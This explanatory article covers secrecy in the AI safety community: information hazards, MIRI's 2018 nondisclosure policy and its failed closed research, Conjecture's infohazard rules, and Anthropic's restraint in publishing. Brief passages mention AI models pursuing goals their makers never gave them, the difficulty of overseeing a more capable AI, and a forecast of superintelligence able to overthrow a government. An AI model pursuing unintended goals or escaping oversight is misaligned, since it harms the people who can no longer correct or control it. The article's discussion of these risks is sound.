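# Self-imposed silence about AGI in the AI safety community

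## What is kept quiet, and by whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Some people who fear it choose to say less about it than they know or believe. They are mostly in the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and forum writers whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. Some withhold research ideas that might help to build AGI, and others avoid saying in public that it may come soon.

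Suppose a researcher is studying why AI models sometimes pursue goals their makers never gave them. Her experiments require training dozens of small models, which is slow, so she changes the training procedure and finds that each model now learns as much in half the time. The change has nothing to do with her research question, but it would let any large AI company build a stronger model with the computers it already owns. She uses the method and tells two colleagues about it, but leaves it out of her paper. She is withholding a capability idea, which is an insight that would help someone build more powerful AI, whatever its original purpose.

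Reticence about prospects means not saying in public how near, how powerful or how dangerous one thinks AGI is. Suppose a researcher with no technical secrets expects AGI within ten years and thinks it may well end in disaster. His friends know this, but when a reporter asks him where AI is heading, he talks about the errors of present systems and gives no date, because he fears that a government convinced that AGI was close would try to build it first.

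In AI safety, capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities research is work that makes them able to do more. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and also the research on that problem. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses a chess comparison to explain why alignment may be hard. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's, and people overseeing an AI much more capable than themselves would be in the novice's position. Timelines are estimates of how many years remain before AGI, and people who expect it soon have "short" timelines. In *The Problem* (2025), for example, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took two decades.

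### The people and organisations

Those writers work at or with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose stated mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world (MIRI 2017). Conjecture is a London start-up founded in late 2021 to do alignment research for profit. Anthropic develops the Claude models and does safety research on them. Open Philanthropy is a large funder that gives away mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and dates its support for AI safety to 2015 (Coefficient Giving 2025). Much of the argument about silence took place publicly on two websites, LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by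 careful calculation, and it supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety.

These organisations did not all keep quiet about the same things. Anthropic withheld some research but spoke openly about how capable AI might become. It wrote in March 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up capabilities progress. In the same document, it wrote that AI might equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade.

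MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most of MIRI's results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, and that its aim was research, not outreach. It explained that plenty of other people motivated by AGI safety were already doing outreach, and that MIRI thought itself better at research. MIRI also said openly that many of its staff found short timelines at least plausible, so it was not concealing its forecast by declining to campaign.

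Silence about the prospect of AGI is harder to document than the withholding of ideas, because an organisation that does not want to talk about AGI has little reason to publish a policy saying so. The clearest description is in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 Transformer article on the movement's distance from ordinary people. According to the article, the field's founding generation reasoned that the work of preventing a disaster should go on "as quietly as possible", so that public or political attention would not set off a race to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything). This journalist's summary, written years later, is good evidence that the reasoning existed but much weaker evidence of how many people acted on it.

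### Information hazards

The community calls something better left unsaid an "infohazard", short for "information hazard". In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The definition is broad enough that his examples include both the genome of a lethal virus and the ending of a film. He sorted the hazards by how the information travels and by what sort of harm it does.

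Two of Bostrom's six routes of travel matter most for AGI. An idea hazard exists when a general idea creates a risk even without detailed instructions. His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A suitably prepared developer may need only that idea to work out the details. When the details themselves are the danger, as with a weapon's blueprint, he calls it a data hazard. The training trick in the first example above is an idea hazard, because one sentence about it might be enough for an engineer at a large company.

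An attention hazard exists when drawing attention to an idea raises the risk of harm, even though the idea is already public. Someone looking for a way to do harm has to search through many possible methods, most of them useless, and pointing out a good one shortens the search. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with humanity's long-run future, gives an example in its digest of writing on infohazards: people had long been able to poison capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, but a spate of poisonings began only after the method got publicity.

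Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers both hazards in its list of things that staff should presume dangerous to leak. The list starts with code, techniques and theories that make AI models train faster. It also includes the fact that Conjecture uses, or is merely interested in using, a faster training technique that someone else has already published. Leaking that fact would reveal that a competent team thinks the technique is worth the trouble.

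Discussing AGI's prospects can draw attention to the technology, which is the reason for keeping quiet about them. A respected researcher who says AGI is ten years away doesn't reveal how to build it, but does show governments and investors where to look. Bostrom noted that concealment can also draw attention, because someone who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

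The feared harm from AGI fits what Bostrom called a development hazard, in which progress in a field gives people new powers with bad consequences, whether or not anyone intends harm. Many of his examples involve an enemy, such as a spy who steals a design, but a company that adopted the faster training method would probably mean no harm. Secrecy is unusually demanding in this case because a capability idea has to be kept from most of the AI industry, including well-meaning colleagues who might mention it to someone else, whereas a military secret has to be kept from a few hostile parties. If just one person who knows the idea decides that publishing it is fine, the secret is out, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

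Bostrom thought the best response to many information hazards was to carry on as though they did not exist, because the benefits of information so often outweigh its dangers, and he warned that "Secrecy breeds corruption." The meaning of "infohazard" has since changed. Conjecture noted that people use it both for information that hurts whoever hears it and for information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads. In arguments about AGI, it usually means only information that would bring AGI sooner.

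### Why alignment research yields capability ideas

MIRI used two pieces of mathematics to explain why people working on safety might have something dangerous to hide. One is interval arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic returns a single, slightly inexact number, while interval arithmetic returns a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. Inventing it took careful thought about errors, and it doesn't make any calculation faster. If insights about alignment are like interval arithmetic, researchers should spread them as widely as they can.

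Probability theory, by contrast, is not enough on its own to sort photographs of cats, and a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it. Yet it was central to how researchers first arrived at machine learning. If a good theory of alignment turned out to be like that, publishing it might open new routes to more powerful AI many years later, which the researchers could not have foreseen. MIRI found both possibilities plausible and concluded that alignment and capabilities work are "close enough neighbors" that many insights should count as risky until proven harmless.

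This argument is about what might happen. MIRI conceded that its published theories, such as its work on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, had no practical use for people building AI at the time. A more concrete case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and further training teaches the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), the researcher Paul Christiano invented the method while he led alignment work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. RLHF makes models follow their users' wishes better, which is an alignment result, and it also makes them easier to sell. Anthropic reported that the community often debates whether RLHF "really" was safety research. Anthropic's own answer was yes, because later safety techniques were built on it. One can accept that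 and still think that RLHF hastened AGI, since the same work can do both.

The labelling matters because of an older idea about the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, thought that people probably cannot prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, but can influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps in what order. So he proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biology, that would mean developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear first and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

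Under this rule, an AGI researcher should publish what helps only with alignment and withhold what mainly helps with capabilities. The woman with the faster training method is following it. The rule gives much less guidance on something like RLHF, which helps with both. Bostrom counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them, and that exception encourages every developer to consider itself the responsible one. The rule also depends heavily on first deciding which technologies are dangerous. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, since it could help against other threats and its own dangers would have to be faced sooner or later. Many people who use his concept today would rank it first among the technologies to slow down.

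Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Differential technology development* that putting the approach into practice requires being able to foresee a technology's effects and to change the timing of its arrival. They found that both are sometimes possible. When they presented the paper on the EA Forum, they remarked that the concept had been discussed extensively, but only within a limited community.

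### Gag clauses, trade secrets and lies

Self-imposed silence is a choice made by someone who could speak but thinks it safer not to. It can look much the same from outside as the silence of a former employee who may badly want to criticise a company but is forbidden to by contract. The distinction is less clear when an organisation makes restraint a rule for its staff. Conjecture asks employees to sign nondisclosure agreements that restate its infohazard policy, and promises to dismiss anyone who deliberately breaks it. The founders chose this restraint on grounds of safety, but the same policy imposes silence on a junior engineer who doubts the reasoning behind it.

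Commercial secrecy is hard to distinguish from silence motivated by safety. Bostrom gave a separate category to the risk that a competitor grows stronger by learning what a firm knows. A company that fears AGI and a company that fears its rivals will both keep a faster training method to themselves, and outsiders see only that no paper appeared. They can tell the motives apart only when restraint costs the company money. In one such case, Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. A firm guarding trade secrets has no obvious reason to delay a product it could sell, but this is the company's own account of a single decision.

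Silence also differs from lying. A researcher who declines to tell a reporter when he expects AGI is withholding his view, but if he said it was fifty years away when he expected it much sooner, he would be deceiving her. Conjecture tried to mark the boundary with meta-honesty, which means being open about keeping secrets and about the rules for keeping them. Its staff should not volunteer that they have a secret, but if someone asks directly, they should say that they follow a policy of hiding certain things and explain why. This works tolerably well for training methods but badly for forecasts, because a researcher who says "I have a view on when AGI will arrive, and I think it would be dangerous to share it" has more or less revealed that view.

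Fear of ridicule can also keep people quiet. Bostrom observed that serious academics may avoid a subject because it attracts crackpots, and AGI was such a subject for decades. Conjecture's policy covers only information about AGI capabilities and explicitly excludes risks to reputation. Individuals have no such policy, and someone who avoids talking about timelines may not know whether they do so to keep the world safe or to protect their career.

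### From 2018 to 2026

MIRI announced its policy in November 2018, and Conjecture published its rules some years later. Public statements became much blunter in 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in *TIME* that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. Leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement, quoted by Bensinger and colleagues, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 MIRI turned towards policy and outreach. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that a congressman held the book up in the chambers of Congress in January 2026. Transformer reported that Yudkowsky and Soares received Senator Bernie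 Sanders at MIRI's offices that February, and in March Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco against the AI race. Connor Leahy, who had been the keeper of all Conjecture's secrets as its head, left that post in 2026. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence (ControlAI, *Superintelligent AI*). In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

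## What did MIRI's nondisclosure policy require, and what came of it?

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced the "nondisclosed-by-default" policy on 22 November 2018. Most results would stay internal, and MIRI would usually release one only if it expected publication to have a specific safety benefit. This reversed the normal scientific practice of publishing unless there is a reason not to.

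The policy mainly affected a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer improves the system's answers by making many small adjustments to a huge number of internal settings. The people who run this process often can't tell why the finished system behaves as it does. MIRI hoped to find another foundation for powerful AI, one that its builders could understand and steer from the beginning. MIRI (2018) said it wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, but it kept the technical details private. MIRI also continued an older line of mathematical research, which it calls agent foundations, and still published some of that work.

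Soares guessed that most outsiders would find the new work purely academic, and said its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. He did not say that MIRI had discovered anything dangerous.

### Soares's reasons

First, Soares thought that early results would be of little use to anyone else. MIRI was seeking what it calls deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Soares's example was infinity. At ten he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and he thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were too. By twenty he understood it, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts and he had learned them. He thought MIRI's notes were still at the confused stage. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory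 notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could reasonably have skipped the notes and waited for the equations.

That explains why MIRI did not want to spend months writing papers, but not why it wanted secrecy, since notes that nobody can use are unlikely to help anybody build AGI. Soares argued that an idea might be useless now and powerful in five or ten years, and that nobody could tell in advance which ideas would become powerful. By this reasoning, interval arithmetic would be safe to publish but probability theory might not be, and Soares could not tell which of the two MIRI's insights would resemble. He concluded that MIRI should be prepared to delay publication for a very long time.

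If MIRI's insights did resemble probability theory, the danger would take a long time to appear, since that theory was centuries old before anyone used it to build an image classifier. Soares conceded that if deep learning, the approach behind today's AI models, was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's theories would hardly have time to influence capabilities. But his colleagues disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. MIRI was also not committed to deep learning as the route to AGI. Sabien, who worked there, recalled that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about what kind of system would get there first. AI has since advanced a long way through deep learning and without MIRI's theories, which is roughly the case in which Soares expected secrecy to matter least.

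He also argued that researchers think better in private. Many at MIRI knew that an insight about alignment might also help capabilities, and they held back from pursuing ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. When MIRI held retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private, participants reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues and consider its dangers only when somebody proposed to publish it. MIRI's earlier practice was more laborious. By one forum commenter's estimate, it spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, its method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

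The evidence for this benefit was how the researchers felt. People may feel freer working in private without producing better work, and MIRI offered no comparison of results. Soares did predict that the policy would, on the whole, speed up MIRI's research significantly.

Finally, MIRI could keep a result secret and still publish it later, but publication was irreversible. Waiting also let it choose its audience, perhaps sharing a finding only with other closed safety groups. Soares admitted that delay would give other researchers less time to build on a result, and that they might waste effort discovering it themselves in the meantime.

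### The costs that MIRI expected

MIRI acknowledged that the policy had drawbacks. It would be harder to attract and judge new researchers, and MIRI would no longer speed up other people's work by sharing insights as they came. Visitors and distant colleagues could give it less useful feedback, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. Keeping secrets would also create social friction and administrative work.

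Soares planned to offset the recruitment problem with workshops, internships and a summer programme, and he wasn't very worried about slowing other people down. He expected MIRI to bear the full burden of lost feedback, lost funding and overhead. He also acknowledged that the policy would make collaboration harder for the few outside researchers working on the same confusions. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and it could accept them in 2018 partly because money had become less of a constraint.

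Recruitment held up fairly well. At the end of 2017 MIRI aimed to hire around ten researchers in two years. It hired eight, with a ninth due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20. Secrecy did not leave the programme short of money either. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), it received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, over two thirds of the total, along with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. It felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. MIRI may still have lost a significant number of small donors, because a person giving $200 cannot ask for a private briefing as a large foundation can.

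### What it was like to work there

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote the fullest critical account by an insider. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes both MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning. Taylor left before Soares announced the policy publicly, so her account covers the early period, when the closed projects were starting.

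Taylor wrote that many of her colleagues were working on secret projects and that she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to admit to having one. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. If Taylor remembered the rule correctly, it seems to conflict with Soares's later public argument that closed research was meant to let colleagues share ideas before worrying about them.

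Taylor also said that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would be developed, on the grounds that discussing this openly would make AI come sooner. She doubted that AGI was close, and Soares remembered her arguing that it would not arrive in their lifetimes, so she would probably have predicted a long wait in the post. She felt pressure to keep quiet even though MIRI was willing to say publicly that many of its staff thought short timelines plausible.

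Soares replied in a long comment on Taylor's second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). As he remembered it, the researchers themselves had asked for closed research. They agreed that a project's leader could keep its results and direction private, but argued over whether each project could also hide its members' names. If one team revealed its members, that might expose another team that wanted to stay hidden. Soares wanted everyone to stop debating this and get back to work, so he told them to come to him if they had trouble. In his view, only the defaults had changed, and Taylor was still free to publicise her own research with his full support.

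Taylor answered that she remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She had complained about it and thought that MIRI might have changed it afterwards. Both were recalling conversations from about four years earlier, and Soares said that his memory was fallible. Their accounts also conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests, because a rule that some researchers asked for can still feel like an order to a colleague who did not ask for it.

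Taylor thought it would obviously have been better to let people say that they had a secret project without saying what it was. Knowing who had secrets would hardly help anybody build AGI. One commenter defended the rule as convenient. His impression was that many researchers preferred to say nothing, because tracking exactly what they were allowed to say took effort and a conscientious person would worry about getting it wrong. Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory. Another commenter pointed out that by the time an organisation knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start practising secrecy. This is a reasonable argument for having some rules early, but it gives little support to this one, which mainly hid who was working on what.

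Taylor's most serious objection was that nobody could check the reasons for the secrecy. MIRI asked employees and donors to accept that certain information was dangerous, but they needed that information to judge whether it was. She had already complained in a 2019 essay about secret reasons for expecting AGI soon. After one conversation with Soares, she believed he had implied that he knew how to build AGI and would not tell her. Soares denied this. He said he had no such design and had only suggested that she try to sketch a program for a safe AI to find out where her understanding failed. The misunderstanding could hardly have lasted if MIRI had shared its secrets with its own staff.

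### The dispute over Kwa's project

A similar argument broke out two years later over a small research team that Soares mentored. Thomas Kwa was on the team from September 2022 to September 2023 and described his time there in a LessWrong dialogue, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023). The team wanted to understand how advanced AI might think and why its alignment might fail as it became more capable. Its members talked to Soares for about four hours a day, roughly one week in six.

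Soares kept most of his detailed ideas about AI from the team because he thought they were close to capability ideas. He reasoned that good researchers could do good work without these ideas, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them. Members needed his approval to share his ideas outside the group, but they could share their own as they saw fit.

In practice they could not separate the two. The project was meant to teach members Soares's way of thinking, so almost any idea a member had was partly his. Before telling an outsider anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which thoughts it came from, and Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. The fear behind the rule was that Soares's and Yudkowsky's mindset was good for capabilities as well as alignment, and would spread through alignment researchers to OpenAI.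 Kwa thought they had too little evidence for this and should have shared more.

Kwa also described criticism that the secrecy rules may have delayed. Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, who pointed out so many problems with their work that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa did not blame the delay on the rules, but they made such conversations harder to have. Soares had expected MIRI to lose this kind of outside feedback.

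Kwa's teammate Jeremy Gillen found the secrecy requirements basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. But he called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and blamed much of the lost time on poor communication between Soares and the team. Gillen's view carries some weight because he worked under the same rules as Kwa, but he joined only in May 2023, around when others on the team thought they had begun to understand what Soares wanted.

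Soares corrected this in the comments, saying that his agreement was with Vivek Hebbar, who had been on the team from the start, and that the other members were to follow Hebbar's judgement about what to keep private, rather than his. He said he had tried to explain this several times, perhaps without success. The team may therefore have spent a year obeying a stricter rule than Soares thought he had made. Taylor may have made the same mistake. It is easy to make, because people who aren't sure what is secret can always stay safe by saying less, and asking may feel like prying.

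Kwa instead proposed working in public until the results became impressive, then going private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so there would be time to make the switch. Anyone who accepts Soares's comparison with probability theory will find this too risky, since the danger there came from ideas that looked harmless for a very long time.

### The fate of the closed research

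MIRI said in December 2019 that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's strategy update that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They had been moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might come and how hard they thought alignment was. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved on to different experiments.

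Soares had predicted two years earlier that secrecy would speed up the research, but the project did not succeed. Secrecy may still have sped it up, since a project that was going to fail anyway could have failed sooner in private. Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He did not list secrecy as a cause, although it could count as bad execution. Taylor thought MIRI had put secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace. Outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy helped or hurt, because MIRI never ran the same project in the open and never published the work.

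MIRI did publish some of its other research in 2020. It was proudest of two mathematical frameworks: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of describing an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis considered. Outsiders could see only the successes that MIRI chose to publish, so these results don't show that openness worked better. MIRI itself warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

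The only evidence for the unpublished part is testimony. In 2018 Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how an AI could justify building a successor that reasons much as it does. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually. A supporter of the policy later noted on LessWrong that the paper had not appeared, and said he trusted Soares to be telling the truth. That trust may well have been justified, but the supporter had no other evidence, and a mathematician who doubted the result had no proof to check.

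Soares's verdict of failure is easier to believe, because he had a strong incentive to describe the work more kindly to supporters who had just given millions of dollars. His verdict is good evidence that the research did not produce a promising route to alignment, but much weaker evidence about whether it was dangerous. A failed safety method can contain a trick that somebody else would find useful, and nobody can rule that out without seeing the work. Still, MIRI had never tried to match ordinary machine learning for speed or efficiency, and its leaders gave up on the approach before it had any practical use. Kwa reasoned the same way about his own project, inferring that a stuck team had probably not found anything severely hazardous. The work MIRI kept secret would most likely not have helped capabilities much.

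If so, the secrecy prevented little harm, and it kept other researchers looking for an alternative to gradient descent from learning which approaches MIRI had tried or where they failed. Failed experiments are often worth publishing for that reason, but MIRI's rule required a specific safety benefit before release, which gave its researchers little reason to write them up. A researcher whose own work MIRI funded suggested judging organisations like this by their public output alone and treating the hidden part as a kind of overhead. By that test, a donor could still have supported MIRI, but mainly for its public work, which was the smaller part.

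### From research to campaigning

MIRI decided in 2018 to leave outreach to others, and it kept to that decision thoroughly. When a critic in the discussion of Taylor's first post charged that MIRI could not decide whether it was a research or an advocacy organisation, a defender could reply that it had basically said nothing for four years.

By then Soares was changing his mind about how he spoke in public. In his 2021 reply to Taylor, he discussed a blog post he had written for MIRI when OpenAI was founded. He had been worried about the new company and thought its plan to give AGI to everyone was dumb, but he had written mostly about his hopes because he thought it politic to praise a newcomer openly and correct it in private. He now called this a mistake and regretted publishing anything on MIRI's blog that was less than fully candid. He intended to speak as himself in future, though he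 admitted he might slip back if a journalist cornered him.

The organisation followed in 2024, when it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It would keep funding some technical work, but it had grown more pessimistic that this could succeed in time unless governments first slowed AI development. It also hoped that speaking candidly would let politicians discuss its view of the danger without embarrassment. A reader who had long wanted the change congratulated MIRI, but wondered whether people it had hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could become campaigners.

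Soares, for one, spoke publicly about AGI, in his book with Yudkowsky and in his speech at the 2026 street protest. MIRI never released the research it had closed to the public in 2018.

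## How do other AI safety organisations decide what to withhold?

Researchers at MIRI sometimes disagreed about what the secrecy rules were. Conjecture wrote its rules down and published them on 29 July 2022, partly so that outsiders could shame the company if it broke them. It also hoped other organisations would adopt similar rules, since two teams can talk more freely when each knows what the other may pass on. Between organisations, the only penalty for breaking the rules was a ruined reputation, which Conjecture thought was enough in such a small field.

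### One project under Conjecture's rules

Conjecture labels every project secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. A private project may be shared with loosely defined groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another alignment organisation. Anyone may know about a public project.

Suppose an engineer on a public project is studying how a language model stores facts, and she realises that one of her planned experiments might show how to train the model faster. She should treat the idea as dangerous until she has checked with the project's leader or with the infohazard coordinator, Connor Leahy. She asks Leahy to make the experiment a separate secret project. He will normally agree, because the policy requires him to justify a refusal. They discuss what the project covers, what she has already written about it, who knows about it and who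 needs to know.

They then draw up an access document listing everyone who knows the secret and any details those people may share more widely. She moves her notes and code into a folder that only they can open. From then on, the team discusses the work aloud where possible, because written messages leave copies. Conjecture warned its staff that a Google document keeps deleted text in its editing history.

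A month later she wants a colleague's help. She asks the project's leader first, then tells every member of the team so that they can object. Leahy decides if anyone does. Even if nobody objects, he can veto the colleague, though he is supposed to do so only when he has private information that makes adding them a bad idea.

A Conjecture researcher with a secret project can tell colleagues at the company that she has one, which Taylor had wanted MIRI to allow. If a researcher from another organisation asks her at a conference what she is working on, she can describe her public projects and say that Conjecture has others it does not discuss. If he describes an idea very similar to hers, she can listen and find out how far he has got, but she can't tell him what she knows, even if she may never get another chance to talk to him. She shouldn't tell her boyfriend either, because then all her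 teammates would have to trust him too.

She has to keep quiet even if the experiment works only because of a training technique that someone else published years ago, because the policy also covers Conjecture's interest in known techniques.

If the experiment turns out to be harmless and she wants to publish it, every member of the project and Leahy must first agree to move it from secret to private. To make it public, every member must agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and two other alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, as the outsiders, but had not confirmed anyone when it published the policy.

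Conjecture will dismiss an employee who deliberately leaks a secret. Leahy judges whether a leak was deliberate, and he has to be open about his reasoning with everyone who knew the secret. If he is the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour judges him. Conjecture treats honest mistakes more gently, because it wants staff to report them quickly.

At Conjecture, a project can become secret at one person's request, and one reluctant member can keep it from being made public later. The most pessimistic person therefore decides, so the company will tend to hide things that were safe to publish, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Conjecture acknowledged that its policy was conservative and gave the risk of a catastrophic leak as the reason. But it also wrote that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and that all their value comes from sharing them. If that is even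 roughly right, the policy may keep many useful ideas from being shared for each dangerous one it contains.

### Keeping secrets from colleagues

Conjecture did not want all its employees to know all its secrets, and explained why with a short calculation. Suppose each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret. The chance that all 30 do so is 0.99^30, or about 74%. It drops to 21% if each person is 95% reliable, and to 4% if each is 90% reliable.

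The calculation assumes that people leak independently of one another, which is roughly true of slips of the tongue but less true in an office where everyone copies a careless boss. It also supports small teams less directly than it seems to. Five people who are each 95% reliable will all keep quiet 77% of the time, but if Conjecture divides 30 such people into six teams of five, the chance that nobody leaks is still 21%. Small teams help because a leak exposes one project instead of all of them, and because a person who knows fewer secrets is less likely to let one slip.

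Only Leahy had access to everything. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, thought this would make it hard for him to plan Conjecture's strategy, because nobody he could talk to would know all the facts. The commenter suggested giving a second person full access. By Conjecture's own arithmetic, adding one person who is 95% reliable would raise the risk of a leak by at most five percentage points, which seems acceptable in return for a second opinion.

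The same commenter expected the rules to be slow. In Lightcone's experience, outside parties take months to do what should take days, and a busy coordinator can hold up a project by not answering. A team might finish two months late because it could not get permission in time to show its work to three people who would have sped it up. The commenter proposed that one person be responsible for each decision, that outside reviewers promise an answer within a month, and that the coordinator answer simple sharing requests the same day.

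Another reader noticed that a secret becomes harder to make less secret as more people learn it, because they all have to agree. This requirement is backwards, since the secrets that many people know are the most likely to leak. A third reader asked how to convince a friend that AGI was near if the best evidence was about capabilities. The policy had no rule for this, although some of the facts it kept secret might also have served as warnings.

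Conjecture expected secrecy to be hard on its staff, who were generally young, were mostly immigrants, and socialised mostly with colleagues, largely by talking about work. Conjecture worried that lonely or stressed people would be more likely to leak. It considered giving people some open work alongside their secret projects, or letting a trusted friend know roughly what a project was about but not how it worked. It did not promise to do either, and said that by default it should avoid employing people who had trouble keeping secrets.

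Outsiders have little evidence of how Conjecture's policy worked in practice. One commenter asked for a report after six months, but pointed out that an honest report might reveal sensitive information. In late 2022 Conjecture adopted a new research plan, cognitive emulation, which aims to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps. It withheld details under the policy, and critics on the EA Forum said in 2023 that they could not judge whether the plan was any good. They suggested showing it to a small group of trusted researchers. They also worried that employees who saw only their own projects might not realise if the company as a whole was making AI more dangerous. This is a more serious problem than delay, because those employees are best placed to stop it. Conjecture said that many people had praised the policy, but that no other organisation had publicly committed to one like it.

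### EleutherAI's open model

Before Conjecture, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a loose research group that works largely in public chat channels and gives away the AI models it builds. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model it believed was the largest of its kind that anyone could download. EleutherAI wanted to let more people do safety research that needs large models, and academics did use its models for that. Others used them to make money, including a company that had lent EleutherAI computing power and sold access to the models.

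Leahy said that EleutherAI had never had a policy of publishing everything. It weighed the benefits and risks of each release, and it would not have released a model more powerful than any that already existed. But a group that lets anyone join the conversation can do little to contain a dangerous idea once somebody has typed it. This was part of the reason for Conjecture's stricter approach, in which staff keep an idea private while they consider whether to release it. Leahy said the aim was to make sharing deliberate, rather than as difficult as possible, though requiring everyone to agree still makes it difficult.

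EleutherAI's limit on powerful models depends on what others have already built. The reasoning is that a model weaker than the best existing ones adds little to the leading companies' capabilities, though it may add a lot to everyone else's. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it held back Claude in 2022.

### Anthropic's restraint

Anthropic generally did not publish its capabilities research. It also said it tried to be careful about demonstrating what its most advanced models could do, even when it published nothing about how they worked. Its alignment research was of two kinds. "Alignment capabilities" meant developing new ways to train models to be helpful and honest, and "alignment science" meant finding out whether those methods worked.

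A reader on LessWrong pointed out that Claude did not fit these categories well. Much of its usefulness probably came from RLHF and similar methods, which Anthropic counted as alignment research, yet Anthropic had kept Claude to itself. An employee replied that the company did not consider any area automatically safe to publish. It weighed each release's expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and it had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. He declined to discuss in detail what Anthropic considered safe, because he did not think doing so would be responsible. Anthropic revealed what it took into account but not, as Conjecture had, who made its decisions and who could overrule them.

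Anthropic's restraint about releasing models did not last. One commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* objected that Claude already seemed better than anything else available when it came out. An employee had recently told this commenter that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front in capabilities, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. Several other people left conversations with the company believing it would release only second-best models. From Claude 3 Opus onwards, Anthropic released models it described as advancing the frontier, and critics complained that it never clearly announced a change of policy. It may not have had a firm policy to change, since the 2023 document describes what Anthropic had done with the first Claude and contains no promise to do the same with later models.

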